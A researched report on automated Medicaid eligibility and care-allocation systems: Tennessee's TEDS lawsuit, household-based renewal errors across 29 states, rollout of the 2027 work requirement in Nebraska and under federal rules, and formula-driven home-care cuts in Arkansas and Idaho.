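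TEDS included the assurance whenever it issued a denial, without first confirming that it had the data for each category. The assurance therefore went to people whose category TEDS had never properly considered. Noe read it in one of her brother's letters and believed that TennCare had considered him as a Disabled Adult Child. Crenshaw called the assurances "inherently misleading" because TennCare knew that TEDS could not reliably evaluate some of the categories.

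The letters were also vague about the law. Until December 2022, the only legal authority they cited for ending someone's coverage was an entire 95-page chapter of TennCare's regulations. More than 179,000 people received a letter with this citation.

Federal Medicaid rules require a notice to cite the specific regulations that support the decision, and the federal appeals court for the region treats a specific citation as part of due process. TennCare argued that it had explained each decision in plain English. Crenshaw answered that the explanation and the citation are separate requirements. In Hill's case, a citation to the rule for Pickle could have let a lawyer see at once that TEDS was using the wrong category.

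Hagan accepted at trial that TennCare had to cite a specific rule. She said it could not do so when the system launched because it was rewriting its regulations. TennCare finished the rewrite in August 2019 but kept the old citation for another three years because other changes to the system had seemed more urgent.

TennCare also deliberately left two facts out of its letters. People who lost coverage because they had not returned their forms could still send them in within 90 days and, if they qualified, have their coverage backdated. Those who missed an appeal deadline could ask for an exception if they had "good cause". TennCare feared that people would delay if they knew about these options, but offered no persuasive evidence that they would. Crenshaw ruled that both omissions violated due process.

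### The "valid factual dispute" policy

Anyone who lost coverage had 40 days to appeal, or 20 days if they wanted to stay covered in the meantime. Staff first looked for appeals they could settle in the person's favour. A TennCare lawyer then checked whether each remaining appeal raised a "valid factual dispute", meaning an alleged mistake that would change the outcome if the person was right. If the lawyer found none, TennCare wrote to ask what mistake the person thought it had made. If the person did not reply, or the reply did not satisfy the lawyer, TennCare closed the appeal without a hearing.

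The policy required people to identify a mistake in a system they could not see, often from a letter that did not name the category or the rule. It still sounds sensible in one respect, because a hearing can't help someone who simply wants a higher income limit.

In 2019 TennCare renewed coverage for Samantha Turner, her husband and their baby but refused it to their two older children. A defect in its eligibility software, TEDS, stopped children from automatically getting a type of temporary coverage when their parents got it. (Other states' systems later made related errors by renewing households as a unit.) Turner could not have known about the defect, but she correctly told TennCare in her appeals that the two children should qualify if the rest of the family did. TennCare asked her to explain what mistake it had made and closed both appeals when she did not reply by the deadline. Her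 daughter then went four months without coverage.

TennCare also closed Caudill's first appeal because she had not explained the mistake, although the Social Security Administration could have confirmed that she received SSI.

Under federal rules, anyone who believes the agency has made an error can have a hearing, unless the only issue is a law that requires an automatic change for a group of people. TennCare treated its ordinary eligibility requirements as laws of this kind. It relied on *Rosen v. Goetz* (2005), in which the appeals court had allowed Tennessee to refuse some hearings when it abolished an entire coverage programme. Crenshaw pointed out that the *Rosen* court had distinguished people who object to a policy from people who say the state has applied it wrongly to them. Turner was plainly in the second group. Crenshaw ruled that the policy, as TennCare enforced it, violated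 the Medicaid Act and due process.

The policy required people only to allege a mistake that mattered, but in practice even this was too much for people like Turner and Caudill. Grusin and Edwards (2024), lawyers at one of the organisations that brought the case, overstate the requirement when they write in their summary, *Case Explainer*, that people had to prove at the outset that they would win.

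TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about ended or redetermined coverage between March 2019 and October 2022:

| What happened to the appeal | Appeals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TennCare settled it in the person's favour without a hearing | 74,629 | 84% |
| It went to a hearing | 6,706 | 8% |
| The person withdrew it | 1,502 | 2% |
| None of these | 5,767 | 7% |

The last row probably consists largely of appeals that TennCare closed under the policy, although the figures don't include reasons. Some of the people in the first row had presumably just sent in missing documents, but a system whose decisions so often change on appeal will also have cut off eligible people who never appealed.

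TennCare's written rules define good cause for missing the deadline as a reason outside the person's control. But under an unwritten policy, TennCare required supporting evidence from people who said they had never received its letter. It did not tell them about this requirement, and it never held hearings on the question. Crenshaw ruled that although due process did not require TennCare to have a good cause rule, it did require TennCare to follow the one it had written.

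### TennCare's defence

TennCare argued that TEDS was a great improvement. One of the two systems it replaced was antiquated, and neither could decide eligibility automatically. TEDS draws on data from many state and federal agencies and can often approve an application overnight. Before the pandemic, TennCare handled about 100,000 annual renewals and 200,000 other eligibility checks a month. Crenshaw accepted that the system works as intended for hundreds of thousands of people.

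Second, TennCare argued that TEDS did consider every category. The system's business rules required it to, and every category had enrollees. TennCare said the process for checking categories was sound, and that people wrongly lost coverage because of bad data, workers' mistakes or other defects. It also said the errors that affected Hill, Vaughn and Davis arose when it moved old records into the new system, which it had to do only once. TennCare added that none of the witnesses had shown that their problems were likely to happen again.

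This describes the design fairly, but the law requires the state to consider the actual person. Crenshaw held that TennCare was responsible for the mistakes of its software and its workers.

The argument that the errors were one-off is stronger for the merged families than for the missing indicators, which TennCare left unfixed for about four years. Pandemic rules limited the damage by suspending most coverage cancellations from March 2020 to April 2023. This also gave TennCare three years to fix the system.

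Errors continued after TennCare resumed cancellations. In May 2023 a worker looked in the usual place for Patrick Guyton's Disabled Adult Child indicator, did not find it and wrongly concluded that he was in another category. His mother wrote on TennCare's questionnaire that he had received SSI and now received Social Security, and sent documents showing that he also qualified on another basis. TennCare still told him that his coverage would end. It admitted the mistake in July, after she appealed.

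### The issues TennCare won

The court had divided the case into fifteen issues. The plaintiffs won nine of them, at least in part. (The ruling's introduction lists a tenth, but Crenshaw's analysis rejects it.)

That tenth issue was whether a letter must explain why the person does not qualify under each of the forty-odd categories. The plaintiffs offered no real argument that it must. They also dropped their challenge to two passages about appeals in the letters. One had told 5,238 people that they could have a hearing only if they thought TennCare had made "a mistake about a fact". TennCare had already changed that wording at the court's urging.

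Nearly half of the hearings in the table took place more than 90 days after the appeal. Federal rules normally require a final decision within 90 days, but TennCare won this point because the federal government had temporarily waived the deadline.

The two remaining issues were reasonable accommodations and in-person help for disabled people. TennCare had to show only that it had some system for granting accommodations, such as letting a person who could not collect her post send documents by email. Crenshaw found that it did, "even if in name only". The official in charge had granted no accommodation requests about redeterminations since at least 2020. The plaintiffs could not identify anyone who had asked for in-person help and been refused. Crenshaw also excluded the testimony of their disability expert, who had not looked at a random sample of cases and seemed to have relied on sources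 the plaintiffs picked.

TennCare won these issues mostly because of how the plaintiffs had framed or argued them, and Crenshaw wrote that the program's treatment of disabled enrollees needed an overhaul.

### Remedy and appeal

Crenshaw ruled in 2024 that TennCare had broken the law. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024) explains that he left the remedy open and ordered the two sides to try mediation. According to Selendy Gay (2024), a law firm for the plaintiffs, the mediation is meant to settle the scope of a court order.

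The plaintiffs want TennCare to restore coverage to everyone in the class who currently lacks it, until it has checked their eligibility lawfully. They did not ask for damages. The class includes almost everyone who has lost TennCare coverage since 19 March 2019. Many of them will have lost it correctly, for example because they moved away or their income rose, but nobody has established how many lost it wrongly.

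TennCare (2024) opposed a broad order in a brief filed after the trial. It argued that the plaintiffs had to identify people whom each disputed practice was likely to harm in future, and accused their lawyers of acting as "armchair administrators". In an earlier brief, TennCare (2024) had said that the 95-page citation was lawful and that the issue was moot because the agency had stopped using the citation. Crenshaw agreed that TennCare had fixed some faults in TEDS, but found that it had not corrected the main problems with its letters and appeals.

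Neither side could appeal straight away because the ruling was not a final judgment, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee confirmed in September 2024 in its *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024). The time limit for an appeal will start only when the court enters a final judgment, either after mediation succeeds or, if it fails, after any further proceedings.

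According to the Tennessee Justice Center, the court will hold a hearing on the remedy if mediation fails, and appeals may follow. As of late 2026, neither side appears to have announced a settlement or an appeal, and the court does not appear to have ordered a remedy. So people who wrongly lost coverage in 2019, and did not find a lawyer or win an appeal, are still waiting for the court to decide what TennCare owes them.

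## Medicaid renewals in thirty states, and the new work requirement

Tennessee's software, TEDS, overlooked people in unusual categories. In 2023 the federal government found a more basic fault in the Medicaid systems of 29 states and Washington, D.C. The software treated each family as one case, although the law required a separate decision about each person. Most of these states now have to change their systems again, because from January 2027 many adults on Medicaid must show that they work or have an accepted reason not to.

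### One family, two income limits

States regularly check whether people on Medicaid still qualify. Federal rules require a state to start with reliable data it already has, such as wage records. If the data show that a person qualifies, the state renews the coverage without asking the person for anything, which is called an ex parte renewal. Otherwise the state sends a form, and a person who doesn't return it loses coverage. Officials call this a procedural disenrolment because the state has not found the person ineligible.

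States have to check each person individually because members of a family can face different income limits. For example, a state might cover adults up to 138% of the federal poverty line and children up to 200%. If a mother gets a better job and wage records now show the family's income at 180%, that is above her limit but below her eight-year-old son's.

| | Legal test: person by person | Coded rule: whole household |
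|---|---|---|
| Mother (limit 138%) | Over the limit, so the state sends a form | Over the limit, so the state sends a form |
| Son (limit 200%) | Under the limit, so the state renews his coverage | Not renewed, because his mother failed the check |
| Nobody returns the form | Mother loses coverage, son keeps it | Both lose coverage |

The mother has little reason to return the form if she knows she earns too much. If she doesn't, the legal test ends only her own coverage, to which she was no longer entitled, but the coded rule also ends her son's, although the state already has the data showing that he qualifies.

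The household rule does harm when some members of a family pass the check and others don't, but not when everyone passes. Georgetown CCF's *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* explains that most of the people it hurt were children, because every state sets higher income limits for children than for their parents.

### What the states admitted

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, found the fault in several states in August 2023. On 30 August it wrote to every state, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands and required them to check their systems and report back.

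Three weeks later, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had admitted the fault. They had to pause procedural disenrolments for the people affected unless they could ensure that nobody eligible would lose coverage because of the fault. Nearly 500,000 children and other people would get their coverage back, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). Nevada and Pennsylvania each reported more than 100,000 people affected.

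That total depends on the states' own reports. Georgia admitted the fault but was still working out how many people it had affected. Florida and Texas told CMS that their systems checked each person individually. Georgetown CCF was concerned about Florida because so many children there had lost coverage for paperwork reasons.

Texas had a different problem because it was renewing hardly anyone automatically (ex parte) and was sending forms to nearly everyone instead. With so few automatic renewals, it would rarely make a mistake in one, so it could truthfully report no fault. It had already ended coverage for between 500,000 and 750,000 children, some of whom had presumably stopped qualifying.

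Many children who lost Medicaid should have moved to the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), which covers children in families with somewhat higher incomes. In the states with separate CHIP programmes and available data, almost a million children had left Medicaid, but CHIP enrolment had grown by only 14,000. Some families may have found other insurance, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many eligible children had no coverage.

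### Why so many systems shared one error

CMS did not explain in its announcement why the fault was so common. The renewal form may be part of the reason. If a family applies together and gets one form, a programmer might store the family as one case with one result. Many eligibility systems also handle other benefits, including food stamps, for which the household is the legal unit, so code that is correct for food stamps could be wrong for Medicaid.

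Shared contractors may also be part of the cause. Private companies build and run many of the systems, and a company that reuses its software in several states can repeat the same mistake in each. But states also run their own systems, and similar rules and forms could lead separate teams to the same design. Establishing the cause would require comparing the states' code and specifications.

The timing is easier to explain. Pandemic rules suspended most cancellations until April 2023, so a child who wrongly failed the check usually stayed insured. Over those three years, many parents' incomes must also have risen above the adult limit while their children still qualified. When cancellations resumed, states therefore had unusually many families like the one in the example and had to check them all in a short period.

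The fault may well have cost some children their coverage before the pandemic. It would have been hard to notice because the record would show that a parent had failed to return a form, which happens often. Testers would also have missed it if their test cases included only single adults or families in which everyone qualified.

### The work requirement

The budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act or H.R. 1, added a work requirement to Medicaid. It applies mainly to adults enrolled through the Affordable Care Act's expansion of the program, which covers people with incomes up to 138% of the poverty line. About 18.5 million adults in 42 states and Washington, D.C., could have to meet the requirement, according to KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems*.

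A person aged 19 to 64 can meet the requirement in several ways:

- 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, or a combination of these and education
- at least half-time enrolment in education
- monthly income of at least $580, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage

Many people are exempt from the work requirement, including pregnant women, parents of children under 14, members of federally recognised tribes, veterans with a total disability rating and people in drug or alcohol treatment. People who are "medically frail" are also exempt. This group includes blind or disabled people and those with a substance use disorder, a disabling mental disorder or a serious medical condition.

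The relevant month also varies. In Nebraska, someone applying in May must have worked in April, but someone renewing coverage needs only one qualifying month since the last renewal, according to *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements* by Nebraska Appleseed, an advocacy group that opposes the requirement. At present that usually means one month in twelve. From 2027, renewals will come every six months, so people will have half as long to complete a qualifying month and twice as many deadlines.

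### What the software has to find out

The state first searches the data it has on each person for a qualifying activity or an exemption. If it finds neither, it must write to the person, who has 30 days to respond before losing coverage.

Officials will be able to identify many workers with a simple income check. Someone paid $15 an hour reaches $580 after about 39 hours, so the income test is easier to meet than the 80-hour test for anyone paid more than the federal minimum wage. Like Robodebt's yearly average, the income test uses data that officials can easily get, but Congress wrote this shortcut into the law.

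The shortcut can only confirm that someone qualifies. A self-employed gardener who works 80 hours but clears $400 fails the income test and still meets the requirement. Other routes leave less of a trail:

| What the law asks | Data a state might use | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person earn $580? | Wage records, credit agencies' data | The records may be old or omit self-employment |
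| Did the person volunteer for 80 hours? | Possibly none | The state has to ask for proof |
| Is the person studying at least half-time? | College enrolment records | The state has to convert course credits into hours |
| Is the person medically frail? | Diagnosis codes in Medicaid claims | A new applicant may have no claims |

Nebraska had not settled several of these points by January 2026, less than four months before its launch. *A Closer Look at Nebraska* (Diana and Mudumala, 2026) reported that officials had not decided what counted as volunteering or which data could show it, and that they were still working out how to convert course credits into hours.

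Temporary exceptions require more rules. Nebraska exempts anyone who has lived in Dawson County at any point since 1 February 2026, because a plant closure there caused high unemployment. It made two other exceptions, for five counties hit by wildfires and eight hit by storms, according to Georgetown CCF's *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*. The software therefore needs a record of where people lived on particular dates, not just their current address.

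Programmers also have to decide what the system should show when it is not known whether a person has complied. Notes on a system update from Nebraska's Department of Health and Human Services describe a screen with three possible results for the work requirement. "Pass" means the person complied or was exempt, and "Blank" means no record exists for the month. "Fail" covers people who did not comply, but also people whose status is "Pending" or "Undetermined".

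The label alone doesn't end anyone's coverage, and workers can open a second screen with more detail. But the wording is risky because a person whose case is pending has not failed anything, and Colorado's caseworkers tended to accept the computer's output.

### Nebraska starts eight months early

Nebraska applied the requirement to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and began checking existing enrollees that summer. The requirement affected about 70,000 people. The state did not plan to hire extra staff.

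Its Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, called the programme a chance to "reach out a hand to our membership" and asked, "Why wait?", in Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026). Supporters argue that the policy will push people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years. Opponents cite research showing that earlier work requirements did not lead more people to get jobs. Many people who lost coverage under those requirements did not know about the rules or could not manage the paperwork.

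Nebraska argued that, in practice, most people would not have to do anything. Before the launch, a spokesperson estimated that the state could use databases to confirm eligibility for about 72% of the group, according to KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*. Gonshorowski later put the figure at 74%. At that rate, roughly 18,000 people would still have to provide proof themselves.

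The state had some reason for confidence. In September 2025 it renewed coverage for eight in ten people whose eligibility it checked, and 88% of those renewals were ex parte. But the ex parte share had averaged 69% over the previous six months, so September may not have been typical. More than half of the people who lost coverage that month lost it for procedural reasons, before the work requirement took effect.

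Nebraska published a nearly 300-page list of conditions that qualify people as medically frail, including types of cancer, dementia, epilepsy, HIV and Parkinson's disease. Staff went through thousands of diagnosis and procedure codes to compile it, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Medically Frail and SUD Treatment Program Exemptions*. Software can use such a list to search a person's medical claims for a matching code.

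This data matching does not require AI. People decided which codes belonged on Nebraska's list, and state employees check eligibility. Federal plans for other states also emphasise automation, shared data and real-time verification. A contractor might use a language model to help write the code, but the checks can be ordinary database searches and if-then rules.

### The federal rule of June 2026

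CMS published its detailed rule on 1 June, a month after Nebraska's launch and seven months before the national deadline. Under the rule, states cannot classify someone as medically frail on a diagnosis alone. They must also assess how severe the condition is and whether it prevents the person from meeting the work requirement.

Under Nebraska's original approach, someone with HIV whose treatment is working well qualifies for an exemption on the diagnosis code alone. Under the federal rule, the state has to find out whether the illness stops that person from working 80 hours a month. Rachel Klein of The AIDS Institute, which advocates for people with HIV, pointed out that there is no diagnosis code for "too sick to work".

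Nebraska DHHS says its staff considered the severity of each condition when they chose the codes. But they judged each condition in general, and the federal rule requires an assessment of the individual patient, which no list of codes can fully provide.

CMS has a case for the stricter test, because many people with a condition on the list can work, and the statute refers to serious medical conditions, not every diagnosis. Mehmet Oz, who heads CMS, described its approach as "forgiving, but we're not foolish". But a state now has to make a medical judgement, or collect evidence for one, where it could have searched a database.

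The rule also restricts self-declaration, which lets people state that they work or are exempt without sending documents. Georgetown CCF's *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) reports a survey of the 43 affected jurisdictions, in which 29 planned to accept self-declaration, 9 were considering it and 5 did not want it. The rule allows self-declaration through 2027 where reliable data are unavailable. From January 2028, states without such data must ask for documents, as KFF's *CMS Requires More Restrictive Definition of Medical Frailty* explains. For medical frailty, a state may accept self-declaration only once in an enrolment period.

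Before the final rule, Georgetown CCF argued that CMS was unlawfully narrowing a choice the statute gives to states. If Georgetown CCF is right, a state that codes the federal rule perfectly will still apply the wrong test, and its programmers and testers could not be expected to notice. In July a federal judge rejected an attempt by 25 states to block the rules, according to Becker's article *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*.

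States had to design their systems before the rule came out. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the requirement, says they had to rely on preliminary guidance from CMS (CBPP 2026). States had also been ready to draw up lists of qualifying conditions, as Nebraska had already done. Daniel Meuse of Princeton University, who advises states, said they would "have to undo work that they did".

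Advocates asked Nebraska to stop cancelling coverage until it had made the changes. The state declined (News Channel Nebraska, *Nebraska DHHS reviewing federal rule on Medicaid work requirements*, 2026).

### Paying the contractors

Nebraska runs its own eligibility system, but many other states depend on private companies, under contracts often worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Deloitte, which built Tennessee's system, is among the companies now helping states prepare for the work requirement.

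The changes will cost an average of $15 million per state, according to an estimate in Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations*. For 43 jurisdictions, that comes to about $645 million.

The federal government is offering $200 million in grants. CMS (2026) announced that technology companies have promised more than $600 million in support. Deloitte, Accenture and Optum are among the companies that agreed to discounts through 2028.

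On paper, the grants and promised support exceed the estimated cost, but the value of the discounts depends on the prices in each state's contracts. Heather Howard, who directs the Princeton programme, expected the discounts to help some states but not all. States had already committed tens of millions of dollars to contractors before the June rule, and they may have to pay more for each correction.

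Discounts lower what a state pays to repair its software, but they don't give the state more time to test the repairs. A company that charges for changes also has less to lose from a late change than the state does.

### What happened to people in Nebraska

Nebraska estimated that about 200 people lost coverage on 1 August. By the end of the month, the state had dropped 533 enrollees and denied 557 applications because of the work requirement.

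Georgetown CCF's *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that 92% of enrollees who lost coverage at renewal had failed to provide information the state requested. That is about 490 of the 533. Among rejected applicants, the share was 84%. Some of these people may have neither worked nor qualified for an exemption, but the state did not establish that before it refused them coverage.

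The true total could be higher. Nebraska turned down another 4,434 applicants for "any other reason", a category that might include more people who struggled with the new paperwork. Others may never have applied because they assumed they would be refused.

The data also support part of the state's case. Of the 2,449 people who kept coverage through a qualifying activity, 97% met the income test, which a database can often confirm. Among all those who kept coverage, 61% did so through an exemption. If the other 39% were those 2,449 people, about 6,300 enrollees passed the check and roughly 8% of those checked lost coverage.

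At that rate, one full round of checks would remove about 5,500 people, far fewer than the 30,000 one forecast predicted for Nebraska. It is too early to dismiss the forecast, because the rate leaves out rejected applicants, and checks will become more frequent in 2027 and documents more important in 2028. In November, *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) reported that further data had strengthened concerns about red tape.

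Pradhan (2026) reported in *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* that Eli McCreary of Omaha learned he had lost coverage shortly after doctors diagnosed him with kidney cancer. The hospital called to say it had cancelled his appointments. According to Nebraska Appleseed, his insurer told him he had a "work issue", although he could barely walk. The insurer later agreed to fix the problem because he had turned 65 and was above the age limit. His treatment started more than two months late.

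He seems to have had at least two grounds for exemption. The state's list includes cancers, and he had been through addiction treatment within the past year. It is unclear from his account whether the state lacked the data, had it and missed it, or sent a request that he never saw. He says he lost "time of my life" to the delay.

The requirement also frightened people it did not apply to. A state employee told a blind mother in Lincoln that she would lose Medicaid when her youngest child turned 14, and the mother considered having a medically necessary port removed from her body while she was still insured. Two more employees could not confirm her category. A fourth found that she was not in the expansion group. As in Tennessee, the letters did not name the person's category, so she could not have checked it herself.

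Outsiders will find it hard to track enrolment in Nebraska's expansion group, because federal figures arrive about six months late and the state does not publish its own regular count. The private insurers that manage the coverage know almost at once whom the state has dropped, because the state stops paying for those members.

### Six more months

National forecasts vary widely. CMS expected 2.3 million people to lose Medicaid in 2027 and more than 3 million a year after that. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Urban Institute, a research organisation, projected losses of between 4.9 million and 10.1 million for 2028. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the requirement would leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, a figure that excludes people who lose Medicaid but find other insurance.

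On 13 November 2026, CMS gave states the option of a "hold harmless" period until 30 June 2027. The work requirement still takes effect on 1 January 2027, and states must still assess whether people meet it. But during this period, a state that takes the option will not refuse or end coverage solely because someone doesn't meet the requirement.

CMS also urged states to use data before asking anyone for documents, and to test whether data matching, letters and decisions work together, especially when information is missing, outdated or contradictory. Tennessee's system, with its missing indicators, would probably have failed such a test in 2019.

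The reprieve needs its own code because people who ignore the questions about work should keep coverage if they otherwise qualify, while people who earn too much should still lose it. A system that records both groups simply as failures, or as forms not returned, will cut off people the reprieve is meant to protect.

The letters could also mislead people. States will probably not have time to rewrite them, so people may read that they must prove they work to stay insured. CBPP's *States Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement* recommends adding a cover sheet that explains the delay. States have until 11 December to tell CMS whether they will use the delay.

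## Home care in Arkansas and Idaho: a formula in place of a nurse's judgement

When a disabled person who needs help at home qualifies for Medicaid, the state must still decide how much help to pay for. Tennessee's software made mistakes about who was eligible, whereas the formulas in Arkansas and Idaho cut the care of people whose eligibility was not in question.

Both states pay for this care through Medicaid waivers, under which the federal government relaxes some of its usual rules. The waivers serve people who could otherwise go into an institution, which usually costs more. Arkansas estimated the average total cost at about $18,000 for a person on its waiver and $50,000 for one in an institution, according to *ARChoices*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which took the state to court over the cuts.

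### How Arkansas set the hours

For years, a state nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help they needed, up to a maximum. The state changed the assessment questions in 2013, but nurses continued to decide the hours until 2016.

| Period | Assessment | Who or what set the weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2013 | About 30 questions | State nurse |
| 2013–2015 | More than 280 questions, called ArPath | State nurse |
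| 2016–2018 | The same questions | Formula |

The formula was called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. The nurse still asked all the questions and scored activities such as eating from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). Only about 60 items affected the result, including diagnoses, treatments, symptoms such as fever, and the help a person needed to eat, use the toilet or move in bed.

The software worked like a flowchart, using these answers to sort each person into one of 23 groups. Each group had a fixed number of weekly hours, which the nurse could not change. For some people, scoring 3 instead of 4 on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month.

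InterRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers, designed the formula. It ranked the groups by need, and one might need two or three times as much care as another, but Arkansas chose the actual hours. The state's Department of Human Services admitted in court that it had lost the data it used to set those hours.

### From 56 hours to 32

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands. After she moved to Arkansas in 2008, a nurse gave her 56 hours of home care a week, the most her programme allowed. An aide got her up and made breakfast, came back at lunchtime, and returned in the evening to put her to bed. Dobbs then stayed for 11 hours where the aide had placed her.

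In 2016 an assessor asked the usual questions, typed in the answers and told Dobbs that she would get 32 hours of help a week. That cut her help from eight hours a day to about four and a half, although her condition had not improved. She had to consider whether to give up trips to church or a clean house. Neither she nor the assessor seemed to understand why her hours had been cut.

A departmental review in May 2016 found that the formula had cut care for 47% of people on the programme, about 4,000 in all. Officials said that many others had gained hours, but published no figures on the size of the changes. Most of the roughly 100 people who went to Legal Aid had been receiving at least 40 hours of care a week and lost 20% to 60% of those hours. Legal Aid concluded that the most severely disabled people had probably lost the most. That is plausible, although people with large cuts are also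 the most likely to seek legal help.

The people who sued said they had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothing and missed treatments, according to a summary of the case by Midpage, a legal research site.

### Diabetes and cerebral palsy

The first error was discovered by accident, during a federal trial in October 2016. Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, had challenged the cut to her care hours. Her lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid, asked Brant Fries, the president of InterRAI, to work out her group from her assessment. Fries's answer differed from the state's. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted the mistake and promised to restore Jacobs's hours.

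The company that ran Arkansas's software had mistakenly installed a version of the formula that ignored problems related to diabetes. Fries later reported to the state that this had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries, but he did not consider the version itself an error. New York used the same version, and Fries thought the other one suited Arkansas only slightly better, so both may be defensible.

The second error was a bug in how the company had coded cerebral palsy. It gave wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours. The company's president accepted responsibility. In internal emails, state officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest the cut. One official eventually wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

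An appeal was unlikely to expose either fault. Senior officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could. Of the 196 people who had appealed at one point, nine had won, mostly Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural grounds.

Dobbs got her hours back after the federal case, then lost them again when the state rewrote its notices and resumed using the formula. The department quietly restored her hours during her appeal, around the time it learned of the cerebral palsy error.

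### The Ledgerwood rulings

In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D. P. Marshall of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas agreed with Jacobs that the state had not given proper notice of the cuts, but rejected her claim that it lacked clear standards. The state kept the formula and began sending people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment.

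Bradley Ledgerwood, a city councillor with cerebral palsy, had brought the federal case with Jacobs. In January 2017 he and six others sued in state court on a different ground. They said the department had not disclosed the new method in the public notice it had to give before adopting the regulation that authorised the formula. Their complaint was similar to Citron's about Colorado's coded rules.

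The court temporarily barred the department from using the formula to cut the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the state Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. The plaintiffs said they had lost an average of 43% of their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. Dobbs's hours were cut by the same percentage.

On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the notice did not describe the nature and significance of the change. The ruling barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule, according to the department's website.

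The department could still adopt the same formula, because the ruling did not prohibit setting hours by formula or establish that 32 hours was too few for Dobbs. The department promptly tried to do so with an emergency rule. Griffen held it in contempt, but the state Supreme Court overturned that finding in 2019. In a dissent reported by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Kemp wrote that the department appeared to have circumvented Griffen's order.

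The department said it had no approved way to assess anyone. By the end of August 2018, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting for their first hours of care and 2,411 people were overdue for reassessment. De Liban argued that the department could let nurses decide again, since federal rules did not require an algorithm. The department said federal officials would not allow that. Luke Mattingly, who ran an agency for older people, agreed that the cuts were wrong but said that 30 hours a week was much better than none.

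The department held five public hearings on the rule that July. Disabled people told legislators that the formula had left them with too little care. Those who objected included Representative Josh Miller, who was enrolled in the programme. A legislative panel approved the rule in September, but its chairman said the formula was "not the system we want". The department replaced the formula in January 2019. That April, the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the state's appeal in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) as moot because a new rule was in place.

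### How Arkansas allocates care now

Under the replacement, the Arkansas Independent Assessment (ARIA), a nurse from the company Optum asks the questions and an algorithm uses the answers to place the person in a tier, which determines whether they are eligible. The state then allocates services through an individual care plan, according to the complaint summarised in *Elder v. Putnam*, a later federal case. Department slides by Hill and Inman (2025) show that a registered nurse still authorises the services in the plan. For personal care, which covers daily tasks such as dressing, Arkansas also has written standards for calculating how long each task should reasonably take.

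An algorithm now helps decide whether people qualify for care, and nurses again help decide how much they get. The lawyers who fought the old formula say in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the new system found 30% of people on the programme ineligible, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. The department later proposed continuing care automatically during an appeal unless the person opts out. A more recent proposal would add the tier rules to the programme's published manual.

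### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho's programme served about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. The state estimated what each person's care would cost and gave them a yearly budget, not a number of hours. Around 2011 it introduced a new formula it had built itself, and some budgets fell by as much as 42%.

An assessor visited the person, usually spoke to a relative or guardian as well, and filled in a form about needs such as feeding and mobility. The software began with a fixed sum, which it called the "constant", and added or subtracted money for each answer. U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of the calculation for one woman, K.C.:

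| Item | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | $24,476.75 |
| Age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

After further adjustments, the software put the final budget into a letter. K.C. then had to draw up a care plan within that budget. If she appealed a decision on the plan, a hearing officer could send it back for reconsideration but could not raise the budget.

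### The trade secret

When people asked how Idaho had calculated their budgets, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret (The Markup, 2020). Officials who heard appeals would say that questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise", according to Richard Eppink of the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group.

Idaho's claim that the formula was a trade secret was weak. Trade secret law exists mainly to protect businesses from competitors, and Idaho had built the formula itself and had no competitors in running its own Medicaid programme. The ACLU sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The court restored people's earlier budgets while the case went on. A federal appeals court upheld this in 2015 because the state's letters did not explain why budgets had fallen.

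The state eventually gave up the secrecy claim in a partial settlement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) put this into effect, giving participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the state's budget methods.

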